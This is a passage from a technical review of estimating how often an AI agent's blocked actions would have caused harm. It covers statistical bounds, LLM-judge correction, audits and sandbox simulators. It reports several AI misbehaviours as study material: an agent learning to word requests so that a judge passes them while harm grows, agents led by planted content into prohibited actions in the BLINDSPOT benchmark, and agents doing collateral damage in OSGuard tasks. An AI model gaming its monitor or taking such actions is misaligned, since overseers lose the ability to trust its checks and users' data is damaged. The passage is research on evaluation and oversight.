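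The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind around 1990. If the agent executes a share p of the actions and a share h of those cause harm, the overall harm rate lies between ph and ph + (1 − p). The gap between the bounds is 1 − p, the share of actions blocked. A larger log gives a more precise estimate of each bound but doesn't narrow the gap.

Bounding is attractive because it needs only a complete record of the harm that executed actions caused, whereas reweighting also needs overlap and a log that contains everything the deciders acted on. Every overall harm rate from 0.96% to 4.96% fits the log equally well, so quoting a single figure requires an added assumption. People who favour bounds start with the full range and narrow it only with assumptions they are ready to defend. For example, an operator might argue that blocked actions are at least as likely to cause harm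 as executed ones, but no more than 20 times as likely. Between 1% and 20% of blocked actions would then cause harm, and the overall rate would be between 1% and 1.76%.

Bounds can also show that a prediction is wrong. If the agent executed 90% of the actions in a category and 5% of those caused harm, the harm rate for the whole category is between 4.5% and 14.5%. An average predicted risk of 7% may be right, but an average of 2% or 20% is wrong whatever the blocked actions would have done. If the guardrail blocks the whole category, the range is 0% to 100%, so the bounds can't rule out any prediction.

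### Deciders who know more than the log

Research on bail, lending and child welfare shows why it's risky to assume that blocked cases resemble executed ones with the same record. In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants with identical files, 50 have family in the courtroom and a 10% chance of missing their trial, while the other 50 have no family there and a 40% chance. The judge can see the families, and releases 45 of the first group and 5 of the second. About 13% of the released defendants fail to appear, but the rate would be 37% for the detained defendants and 25% for all 100 if they were released. Reweighting can't correct this, because every file has the same 0.5 propensity for release. Assuming that none or all of the detained defendants would fail to appear gives bounds on the overall rate of 6.5% and 56.5%, a wide range that contains the true 25%.

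Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that a lender sees repayment only if it offered a loan and the applicant accepted, and either party may have acted on private information. The bias can also go the other way. If doctors give a drug only to patients in critical condition and the data don't show how ill they were, the drug will look worse than it is.

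Rambachan and colleagues have the analyst state, for each set of features, how far the outcome rate among unselected cases could lie above or below the rate among selected ones. Their method then calculates bounds on the predictor's accuracy. They applied it to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. When they ignored hidden factors, the bank's benchmark credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how strong hidden factors would have to be for that difference to disappear, so that readers could judge whether such factors were plausible. The method still requires overlap because it compares unselected cases with selected ones that have the same features.

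### Strict and lenient deciders

Courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. A lenient judge's records therefore include outcomes for some defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained, leaving those outcomes unobserved.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used differences in judges' leniency to compare algorithms with judges. Their method, contraction, starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are on record. An algorithm then picks the riskiest of them to detain, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. If the remaining defendants have a lower rate of misconduct than those the stricter judge released, the algorithm chose better. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025), these studies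 showed that algorithms could outperform some judges. Contraction can only test rules stricter than the lenient judge, because no outcomes are recorded for the people that judge detained.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) combines different judges' records using Manski's bounds. Each judge's records give a range for the misconduct rate if everyone went free. Because cases are randomly assigned, all the judges faced the same population, so the true rate must lie within every judge's range. For example, if one reviewer's records give a range of 0.96% to 4.96% for the harm rate of an agent's actions, and a stricter reviewer's give 1.5% to 11.5%, the true rate is between 1.5% and 4.96%. The stricter reviewer's lower bound is higher because that reviewer let through some harmful actions that the lenient one would have blocked.

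They applied this to about 311,000 New York City cases with Black defendants and 285,000 with white defendants, all from 2008 to 2013. Misconduct meant missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Release rate | 69.7% | 76.5% |
| Misconduct among those released | 32.9% | 26.9% |
| Misconduct if all went free, judges pooled | 22.9% to 53.2% | 20.6% to 44.1% |
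| Misconduct if all went free, judges combined | 32.3% to 43.5% | 28.1% to 39.2% |
| Implied rate among those detained | 30.8% to 67.9% | 31.9% to 79.2% |

The pooled row treats all the judges as one decider and follows from the two rows above it. Using the differences between judges narrowed the range from 30 points to 11 for Black defendants and from 24 to 11 for white defendants.

The last row matters most for calibration, because detained defendants are the equivalent of blocked actions. Including sampling error widens its ranges to 21–86% and 12–91%. A risk tool that gave the detained Black defendants an average risk of 15% would be wrong, but the data can't show whether an average of 40% or 70% would be more accurate.

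Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, who assembled the data, had instead fitted a curve to the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. When Kolesár and colleagues repeated this, a straight line gave a misconduct rate of 56% among the detained Black defendants, a quadratic curve gave 66% and a local linear fit gave 68%. The straight line's 95% confidence interval, 53% to 60%, excludes both other estimates. The choice of curve mattered more than the stated uncertainty, which is good evidence for the bounding view.

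Economists call the deciders' varying strictness an instrument. Besides random assignment, the method requires that deciders affect outcomes only through the decision itself. A reviewer who edits an agent's requests before approving them would violate this. Many studies also assume that all judges rank defendants in the same order of risk and differ only in the level of risk at which they detain. Kolesár and colleagues prove that this assumption doesn't tighten the bounds when one of the two outcomes is certain. That is the case here, because a detained defendant can't commit pretrial misconduct. The same holds for a guardrail if blocking an action does no harm. According to *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for such studies, there are typically many deciders, so estimates of each one's leniency are noisy.

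Chen and colleagues show that data from several deciders can give an exact harm rate if we also assume that the hidden factors that make reviewers disagree are unrelated to risk. With two reviewers, the formula divides the difference in their recorded harm by the difference in the share of actions they allow. If one allows 96% of actions and records harm in 0.96% of all cases, and the other allows 90% and records harm in 0.6%, the estimated harm rate for all actions is 0.36/6, or 6%. This is the rate among the extra actions the more lenient reviewer allowed, and it equals the overall rate only if the assumption holds.

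This assumption can fail badly, as it does in the New York data. The corresponding ratio there is 49.7% for Black defendants and 48.1% for white defendants, both above the upper bounds in the table. The judges disagreed mostly about defendants who were riskier than average. Chen and colleagues call the assumption overly strong. For cases where it fails, they derive bounds that extend Manski's and train a classifier to minimize the worst-case error within those bounds.

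### Filling in labels where experts agree

Some cases would have no observed outcome no matter who made the decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes trusting the experts on these cases. The analyst first trains a model to predict the human decision. If the model predicts less than a 5% chance that anyone would have selected a case, the analyst records the experts' implied prediction as if it were the outcome. The remaining cases get the usual propensity weights.

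De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova tested this on 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014. Call workers decided which referrals to investigate, and the outcome was whether the child went into care outside the home within two years. Filling in the labels did not change overall performance on the real data, probably because the model could predict few of the workers' rejections with high confidence. It helped a great deal on partly artificial data in which the workers confidently rejected many cases. But the researchers built those data so that the confident rejections were always correct, which is the assumption in question.

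The method doesn't correct for hidden factors either, as the paper acknowledges. It would also be circular if applied to a guardrail. A program with a fixed threshold blocks the same actions every time, so its decisions are consistent whether or not they are right. Labelling those actions "harmful" would move the estimate to the top of Manski's range and make every block look correct.

### Comparing policies without knowing their error rates

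An operator often needs to know only whether one policy is better than another, and bounds can sometimes show this even when neither policy's error rate is known. Suppose human reviewers blocked 30% of the actions in a category, while 60% went ahead harmlessly and 10% went ahead and caused harm. The operator's current algorithm would block the whole category. Even on the assumption most favourable to the algorithm, that all the actions the reviewers blocked would have caused harm, only 40% of the category is harmful, so allowing everything makes fewer mistakes than blocking everything.

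*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* generalises this argument. Liu, Molinari and Velez assess an algorithm by its accuracy for each of two groups and by its fairness, which they measure by comparing the share it selects from each group. They fill in every missing label with the current algorithm's own decision, which makes that algorithm as hard as possible to improve on. If the algorithm is inefficient even with those labels, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. They also calculate the largest improvement that such an alternative can guarantee.

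The result requires some harmful and some harmless outcomes on record for every combination of features, so it doesn't apply to categories that the reviewers always blocked. The October 2026 draft contains no application to real data. It also counts all mistakes equally, which matters for guardrails. If a needless block counts as one penalty point and a missed harm as ten, blocking the category in the example adds at most 90 points per 100 actions and allowing it adds at least 100, so the bounds still settle the question, but in favour of blocking.

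### Limits on hidden factors in conformal prediction

Two groups independently brought this kind of reasoning to conformal prediction in 2021: Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, and Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects*. Their methods limit how strongly hidden factors can influence the decision, using a number called Γ (gamma). As before, T is 1 if the agent executes the action and x stands for the logged features. Let u be whatever else the decider knew. The assumption is that

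1/Γ ≤ [P(T = 1 | x, u) / P(T = 0 | x, u)] ÷ [P(T = 1 | x) / P(T = 0 | x)] ≤ Γ

The hidden information can multiply or divide the odds of execution by at most Γ. If Γ is 1, it has no influence on those odds, and the method is the weighted conformal prediction of Lei and Candès.

With Γ above 1, the correct weight of an executed case is unknown, but it must lie between these limits, where e(x) is the propensity:

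1 + (1/Γ) × (1 − e(x))/e(x) and 1 + Γ × (1 − e(x))/e(x)

The method then sorts the calibration cases by score and finds the lowest threshold that guarantees the target coverage even under the worst-case weights. For each candidate threshold, it gives the cases at or below it their smallest possible weights, and gives the cases above it, along with the new case, their largest. The threshold is acceptable if the cases at or below it still hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. A higher Γ raises the threshold and widens the sets.

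Suppose human reviewers made the decisions in the earlier log, which has 1,000 executed routine requests (propensity 0.5) and ten executed risky ones (propensity 0.01). At Γ = 1, the 95% set for a new risky request had a finite threshold. At Γ = 2, each routine case has a weight of at least 1.5 and each risky one at least 50.5, while the new request could have a weight of up to 199. The calibration cases are therefore guaranteed only 2,005/2,204 of the total weight, or 91%. Because this is below 95%, the 95% set must contain every outcome, as it already does once Γ reaches about 1.33.

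Jin and colleagues applied the method to data on a school programme intended to change students' mindsets. For each participant, they predicted a range, with 90% coverage, for the student's achievement without the programme, and they counted the students whose actual achievement was above that range. At Γ = 1, 19.6% of participants showed a benefit by this standard, compared with 6.8% at Γ = 2 and 3.5% at Γ = 3. Most of the individual benefits could therefore be detected only by assuming that hidden factors had little influence.

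In simulations with hidden factors, sets that ignored them fell short of their target coverage, while sets calculated with the correct Γ reached it. Yin and colleagues also checked whether their intervals were wider than necessary. In a deliberately difficult simulation, shrinking them by more than about 10% to 15% pushed coverage below the target.

### When the bounds settle a decision

Manski's bounds are most useful when harm is common relative to the share of missing outcomes. About a third of released defendants in New York committed misconduct, so an 11-point range is informative. If only one executed action in 10,000 causes harm and the guardrail blocks 4%, the overall rate is between 0.0096% and 4.01%, so the upper end is more than 400 times the lower. The upper end would fall to twice the lower only if the guardrail blocked about one action in 10,000. For catastrophes, the upper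 end is essentially the share of actions blocked.

Even when outcomes are common, the data may not show what a policy would do if the policy gives people discretion. Kolesár and colleagues considered a quota that would make the stricter 90% of New York judges release as many defendants as the most lenient 10%. The bounds on the misconduct rate among the newly released were 0% and 100%, because the strict judges might choose only people whom no judge had released. Giving all the cases to the lenient judges instead would produce the same release rates, but the data would then imply a single misconduct rate, about 53% among the additional Black defendants released.

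The team narrowed the quota's bounds by assuming that strict and lenient judges seldom disagree, and set a limit on that disagreement using panels of appeal judges in São Paulo who had ruled on the same cases. If strict judges would detain at most 2.5% of the Black defendants whom lenient judges would release, the misconduct rate among the newly released would be 45% to 58%, or 26% to 77% with sampling error. The range is useful, but it depends on bail judges in New York agreeing about as often as appeal judges in São Paulo.

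A similar quota requiring prosecutors in Massachusetts to drop more misdemeanour cases could change the rate of new criminal complaints by anything from −9 to +9 points. Ruling out an increase would require the prosecutors to agree even more closely than the São Paulo judges, unless one also limits how much the effect varies between defendants. Kolesár and colleagues found that much agreement hard to believe.

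Choosing Γ raises the same difficulty. Yin and colleagues suggest leaving out each recorded feature in turn and measuring how much the estimated odds of treatment change. They did this with a survey of 1,107 people to study whether eating a lot of fish raises blood mercury, and judged a Γ between 1 and 3 plausible. They found fairly strong evidence of an increase for some individuals at values of Γ up to 2. They add that subject experts still have to decide whether hidden factors could be stronger than the recorded ones.

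Human reviewers of AI agents could easily act on hidden information that requires a large Γ. Suppose reviewers approve 1% of a certain kind of request. At Γ = 2, hidden information can raise the chance of approval to about 2% or lower it to about 0.5%. But a reviewer may approve one request because a colleague has just confirmed it by phone, and reject the others because no one called. If the call raises the chance of approval to 50%, Γ has to be at least 99. Γ also limits how much outcomes can differ between blocked and executed actions with the same features, so the earlier assumption that blocked actions are up to 20 times as dangerous would require a Γ of at least 20.

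A guardrail that runs automatically on logged inputs has no hidden factors, so its Γ is 1. But if it blocks every action above a fixed threshold, there is no overlap above that threshold, and no value of Γ narrows the range for those actions. The range stays at 0% to 100% unless the operator lets some of them through or uses evidence from elsewhere.

Jin and colleagues report, for each person, the smallest Γ at which the evidence for an effect disappears, so they don't have to choose a value themselves. Rambachan and colleagues do much the same with their credit scores. This lets a regulator and a developer disagree about hidden factors while working from the same calculation. Somebody still has to decide which values are realistic, and a developer who wants permission to run a less restricted agent has an incentive to argue for a low one. If one decider handled all the cases, nobody can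 use the log to prove the developer wrong.

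## Using proxy labels in place of harm

A proxy label, an observable substitute for harm, can help with the kinds of action that a guardrail always blocks, about which reweighting and bounding reveal little. It can help because operators can choose a proxy that exists for every action. They can count near misses, in which an action almost caused harm, and precursors, which are the early steps of a known type of accident, or log violations of written rules. They can also ask experts to mark proposed actions as safe or unsafe, or have a language model judge them, which costs far less.

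Near misses are an appealing proxy for catastrophes because they are more common. Suppose one action in 100,000 causes a catastrophe and one in 500 causes a near miss. A log of 9,600 executed actions will probably contain no catastrophes but about 19 near misses. If the operator also knows that one near miss in 200 turns into a catastrophe, multiplying the two rates gives the catastrophe rate of one in 100,000. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done something similar since 1979. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates the probability that each event reported by reactor operators would have led to core damage. These probabilities come from risk models of the plant, because core damage is too rare to count.

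Experts and judges can assess an action without anyone executing it, so their verdicts could fill in the two empty rows of the earlier calibration table, which cover the 400 blocked actions. Sometimes the operator also cares about the rule violation itself. A bank that forbids its agent to send customer records to outside addresses, for example, may want to predict breaches of that rule whatever happens to the records afterwards. In that case the violation isn't a proxy, and ordinary calibration works.

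### What a proxy has to satisfy

Medical researchers have long used surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure, so that they don't have to wait for strokes or deaths. Ross Prentice proposed the standard criterion in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome, the main condition is roughly

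P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

A surrogate must predict the outcome, and once we know the surrogate, also knowing the treatment must not help us predict the outcome any better. For an AI agent, the treatment could be the agent's version, the surrogate a judge's verdict, and the outcome harm. Harm would then have to be equally common among the actions the judge passes, whichever version proposed them.

A proxy can correlate with harm and still be a poor substitute for it, as doctors learned from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. The trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular beats had already responded to treatment. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died over an average of ten months, more than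 twice the rate on placebo (26 of 743), even though the drugs had suppressed their irregular heartbeats.

A guardrail that sends blocked actions back for revision could produce the same pattern. If the agent learns to word its requests so that the judge passes them, the judge will flag fewer actions while the harm stays the same or grows.

Prentice's condition is hard to meet and to check. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes it as conceptually important but of limited practical use. One common check, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* lists among four conditions, is whether the treatment's effect on the outcome stops being statistically significant after adjusting for the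 surrogate, but a small study can pass this check because it has too few patients to detect a remaining effect.

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) applies another criterion from medicine to products built on language models. A proxy meets it if, across many past changes to a product, the changes that improved the proxy also improved the real outcome. Schultzberg proves that neither this criterion nor Prentice's implies the other. Prentice's can hold in every experiment even when a gain in the proxy gives no information about whether the outcome improved, for instance because the link between them differs from one experiment to the next.

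Noise can make a good proxy look weak. In Schultzberg's running example, a customer-support agent, the true effects on the proxy explain 60% of the variance in the true effects on the outcome, but the estimate from a noisy log would be only 24%. Noise doesn't explain the weak relationship in his real data, 183 experiments from the media site Upworthy, because the proxy and outcome measurements were both precise. Under the decision rule, every change went to a live test. A team that acts on the proxy alone also faces the selective labels problem, so he recommends still testing some of those changes at random to check whether the relationship holds.

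### Correcting a judge with a small audit

A proxy doesn't have to be right if someone can measure how wrong it is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap labels with a few trusted ones. For an average, such as the share of actions that are harmful, the estimate is

corrected rate = judge's rate on all actions − (judge's rate on audited actions − people's rate on audited actions)

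Suppose a judge flags 2% of 10,000 actions. People audit a random 500 of the 10,000 and find harm in 3%, while the judge flags 2% of the same 500. The judge's rate is one percentage point too low on the audited actions, so the corrected rate is 2% − (2% − 3%) = 3%.

The audit alone would also have given 3%, so what the judge adds here is precision. The 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus

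1.96 × √(σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N)

where f is the judge's label, Y the people's label, σ² a variance, n the number of audited actions and N the number of judged ones. If the judge's 10 flags in the audit are all among the people's 15, the interval is 3% ± 0.9 points. The audit alone gives ± 1.5, and matching the judge's help would take about 1,340 audited actions instead of 500. But the same totals could hide a much worse judge, one that caught 5 of the 15 and wrongly flagged 5 others. The corrected rate would still be 3%, with an interval slightly wider than the audit gives by itself.

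A later version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its labels correlate poorly with the trusted ones. Its developers wrote that it would always improve on using the trusted labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only with enough trusted labels, because PPI++ also uses those labels to estimate how good the judge is. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of trusted labels. This threshold is about 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.045 with 500. The bad judge in the example has a correlation of about 0.39, so with 500 labels PPI++ could still benefit slightly from it.

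*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's labels can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. This is discouraging for evaluating the newest agents, because there may be no better model to judge them.

Even a perfect correction only recovers the labels the auditors would have given all 10,000 actions. The 3% is a harm rate if the auditors could see what each action led to; otherwise, it's the share of actions they would disapprove of.

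### When the judge's error rates change

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen developed for medical screening in 1978. It needs the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful actions it flags) and its specificity (the share of harmless ones it passes):

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

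The better judge in the example has a sensitivity of 10/15 and a specificity of 1, so Rogan and Gladen's formula gives 0.02/0.667, again 3%. The formula and prediction-powered inference give different estimates when the workload changes. If harmful actions become twice as common and the judge still catches two thirds of them, it flags 4% of actions. Rogan and Gladen's formula then gives the correct rate of 6%. Prediction-powered inference with the old audit gives 5%, because it adds only the one percentage point that the judge missed in that audit.

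The formula relies on the assumption that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they differ between the models under evaluation. The formula divides by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, so a low J magnifies any calibration error. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Using one calibration for both models ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. In simulations where J differed enough between models, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one.

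An operator who updates an agent should therefore audit the judge again on the new version. The method in Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) includes such an audit. It calibrates a judge's scores on one system, then uses a small set of trusted labels from each new system to check whether the average error is still zero. In a test on 4,961 prompts and five systems, the 95% intervals from raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs, while the corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time. The calibration carried over to three other systems but overestimated the scores of a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31, a failure that the check caught. However, the "trusted" labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can match an expensive one, but not that it can match human judgments or actual outcomes.

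Using a stronger judge or several judges does not reliably remove errors from the labels. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that the more accurate ones were less biased, but one of the strongest, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing swapped places. Three independent judges that are each right 90% of the time would be right 97% of the time by majority vote. But real judges tend to make the same mistakes, and the study found that a jury did not reliably correct them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output.

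### Passing a safety test with an imperfect judge

A regulator may want to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that keeps the chance of passing an unsafe model at about 5%. The test uses the human audit to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, then calculates what share of actions the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit. It sets the threshold for passing below that share to allow for uncertainty in both data sets.

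In the running example, the better judge would flag about 3.3% of actions if the agent's harm rate were 5%. Allowing for uncertainty, which comes mostly from having only 15 harmful cases in the audit, lowers the pass mark to about 2.3%. The judge flagged 2%, so the agent passes. If the limit were 4%, the pass mark would be 1.8% and the agent would fail.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on two data sets of toxic comments and on SafeRLHF, a data set for judging the safety of model responses. It kept false passes near 5%, and it approved more of the safe models than a test using only the human labels when the judge was good, but did worse than that test when the judge was poor. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually approved even more safe models, but no practical method came close to a version that knew the judge's error rates exactly. Feng and colleagues call this difference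 the oracle gap, and it comes from having to estimate those rates from a small audit. They also warn that their approximations may fail for rare events, and that any bias in the human labels carries over to the certificate.

Another approach is to keep only the automatic labels that are probably right and give the rest to people. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction. The method records the model's uncertainty for each label in a calibration set that turned out to be wrong. It accepts a new label if the model's uncertainty is unusually low compared with those known mistakes, using a standard correction for multiple tests to set the cutoff. On hard mathematics problems, with a target of at most 5% wrong labels among those accepted, 4.72% were wrong, compared with 11.32% for another method. On a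 different set of mathematics problems, it accepted 95% of the correct labels, while the best alternative accepted 43%.

As with ordinary coverage, though, a judge that labels everything "safe" meets the target easily when harm is rare.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) considers systems that may withhold some of their answers. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and at most a share α of the released answers may be wrong, any method must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all answers. With 24% wrong and a 10% target, the minimum is 15.6%, which a system can reach only if every answer it withholds is wrong.

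Kotte then tested 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and target, using six models and eight data sets. At error targets of up to 20%, the best of three statistical bounds could certify only 80 of the combinations. When he set the threshold on one data set and applied it to another where the model's error rate exceeded the target, the error rate among the released answers also exceeded it in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold along the way didn't bring any of those 14 within the target.

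### Harm too rare for the audit

All of these corrections use the harmful cases in the audit to estimate how often the judge misses harm. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, an audit of 500 random actions has about a 0.5% chance of containing even one harmful action. Without one, the estimate of the judge's sensitivity is zero divided by zero, so the audit can't distinguish a judge that catches every such harm from one that catches none. An audit with no harmful cases rules out, at 95% confidence, only harm rates above about 0.6%, which is 600 times the true rate.

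The standard prediction-powered interval can be misleading here. If the judge flags none of the 10,000 actions and people find nothing in the 500, every variance in the formula is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. An operator would have to audit a million actions to expect to find ten harmful ones. At two minutes each, that is about 17 years of full-time work.

Auditing the flagged actions first is an improvement, but it reveals only the judge's false alarms, not the harmful actions it missed. Suppose 100 of 10 million actions are harmful and the judge flags 10,000, including 60 of the harmful ones. People can check all 10,000 and remove the false alarms, but the 40 misses are scattered among 9.99 million unflagged actions, or about one in 250,000. As the judge improves, the remaining misses become rarer and therefore harder to measure.

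Human auditors also get worse at finding things that are rare. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this effect on a platform where people label medical images. Abnormal blood cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images throughout, and either 20% or 50% of the practice cases with known answers. They recommend adjusting the share in the practice cases, asking for probabilities instead of yes or no, and recalibrating the answers afterwards. These measures are sensible, but the abnormal cells in the experiment were 20,000 times as common as a harm with a rate of one in 100,000.

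Researchers who study rare model outputs face the same problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling would take too much computation. One alternative is to search for inputs that trigger the output, but for the rarest outputs the search often finds none, which gives an estimate of zero.

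### Labels that people assign before the action runs

Several benchmarks for guardrails consist of proposed actions that people have labelled in advance. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) contains 324 actions for agents that operate a desktop computer, each with the user's instruction and the state of the screen. Annotators labelled 80 actions as allowed, 116 as unrelated to the task but harmless, and 128 as unsafe, meaning they would cause or materially enable a consequential side effect that the task didn't require. A language model made up 217 of the actions, each at a point where the researchers had interrupted the agent.

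The annotators saw the same information as the guardrail gets. This makes the benchmark a fair test of judgement, since a guardrail isn't penalised for missing something it wasn't shown. It also means that the label is another prediction of harm. If deleting a folder would break a program that isn't visible, the annotator and the guardrail may both approve the deletion, and the guardrail's answer is then scored as correct.

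A guardrail can be perfectly calibrated to annotators' labels and still misestimate the chance of harm. Suppose annotators mark 30 of 100 similar actions as unsafe, but only 5 would cause harm. A guardrail that gives each action a 30% chance of harm matches the labels, but its estimate is six times too high. If the annotators had marked only 1 action as unsafe, a guardrail that matched the labels would estimate a 1% chance of harm, which is five times too low. Both guardrails would have equally good calibration scores on a benchmark that uses the annotators' labels.

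A second part of OSGuard records outcomes. In each of its 45 tasks, the obvious shortcut does some damage, such as deleting a user's entire browsing history when the user asked to clear only the YouTube entries. After each run, a program checks whether files, permissions and settings are as they should be. Without a guardrail, the agent finished all 45 tasks but did damage in 17 (37.8%). Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then added the guardrail that had scored best on the labelled actions, with 79.9% accuracy, and the number of damaging runs fell to 15. Of the two runs that no longer did damage, one finished the task safely and the guardrail stopped the other. The guardrail also stopped a run that would have been fine.

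Part of the gap arises because these tasks are harder, and the same guardrail was right on only 50% of labelled actions taken from them. Also, 45 runs are too few to measure a small improvement. Still, anyone who had used the 79.9% figure to predict how much damage the guardrail would prevent would have been badly wrong.

Scores also depend on which benchmark's labels are used. DeAction, a guardrail that came with the earlier benchmark MisActBench, reached 84% accuracy there and 58% on OSGuard with the same underlying model. It caught 21% of the actions that OSGuard's annotators considered unsafe. The benchmarks contain different actions and define their categories differently, so neither accuracy figure is wrong. But a probability calibrated to one set of labels may not be calibrated to the other, and the labels alone are not enough to determine which set is closer to the harm that would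 have occurred.

As the checks in OSGuard's second part suggest, researchers could run each labelled action in a disposable copy of the desktop, compare the files and settings before and after, and replace the annotator's prediction with what happened in the copy.

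## Producing the missing outcomes in a simulator

Running a blocked action in a copy of the agent's computer produces the missing outcome. Suppose the operator in the earlier example runs each of the 400 actions that the guardrail blocked ten times in this way. The 300 actions with an average predicted risk of 20% cause harm in 300 of their 3,000 runs, and the 100 actions with an average of 80% cause harm in 600 of their 1,000. The two empty rows of the calibration table now have frequencies of 10% and 60%. On this evidence, the guardrail overestimates the risk, because the blocked actions would have caused about 90 harms rather than the predicted 140.

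None of the earlier methods can supply outcomes for actions that the guardrail always blocks. A simulator is a program that generates the outcomes of actions. The experimenter chooses which actions to run in it, so there is no propensity to estimate and no hidden reason why some actions went ahead and others didn't. The experimenter can also run actions that nobody would try in the real world, such as deleting a hospital's patient records, without hurting anyone.

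An operator can also run the same action in a simulator 1,000 times from the same starting point and measure how often it causes harm. In the real world, a particular action in a particular situation happens once, so the only way to check a 20% prediction is to group it with similar predictions.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single run can miss many of the situations in which an AI agent can take a prohibited action. The benchmark places agents in simulated workplaces and attacks them through simulated users or planted content meant to lead them into prohibited actions. When each combination of scenario and attack was run once, GPT-5.6 Sol took a prohibited action in 3% of the combinations. When each was run ten times, it did so at least once in 11%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 23% and 51%.

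Simulated outcomes are useful only if they resemble real ones. Researchers call the difference between the two the sim-to-real gap, and its causes depend on how the simulator was built.

### Engineered simulators

In an engineered simulator, people write down the physics and a program calculates what follows. Because the program applies its rules exactly, researchers can make very clean comparisons. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes one such simulator, Interphyre, which always produces the same result from the same random seed and actions. In that paper, a researcher saves the complete physical state partway through a run, restores it in two branches and changes one thing in one of them. Any later difference between the branches comes from that change, so the researcher sees both potential outcomes of a single case.

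A simulator differs from the real world wherever its engineers measured something badly or left it out. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) mention lighting, object texture, friction and contact physics as common problems for robot arms. These errors can greatly affect predictions of harm, since a slightly wrong friction coefficient can determine whether the simulated robot drops what it is holding.

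### Copies of a software environment

If an agent works on a computer, its environment is already a program, so an operator can copy it at the moment of decision instead of modelling it. To define a good copy, *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) calls a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) forkable at horizon h if any fixed sequence of h actions leads to the same probability distribution over what happens next, whether it starts from the original state or the restored copy.

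Copying an agent's environment now takes little time. *DeltaBox* (2026) can return a sandbox to an earlier state in milliseconds, and it saves states while the agent waits for its language model to respond. *Planarian* (2026) saves remote state along with local state, so the two stay consistent when an agent returns to an earlier point or starts a new branch.

Asif and colleagues describe how to use such copies to study safety decisions. Their procedure rewinds a recorded run to just before a dangerous action, keeping the conversation, tool outputs and environment state. It then substitutes a different response, such as blocking the action, asking for approval, narrowing the request or letting the action proceed. Comparing the resulting branches can show the least restrictive response that still prevents the harm. Asif and colleagues distinguish branches that someone actually ran from those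 whose outcome follows from a fixed rule and those whose outcome is only an estimate. Only the first kind adds an observed outcome, and the published results cover whole runs rather than branches.

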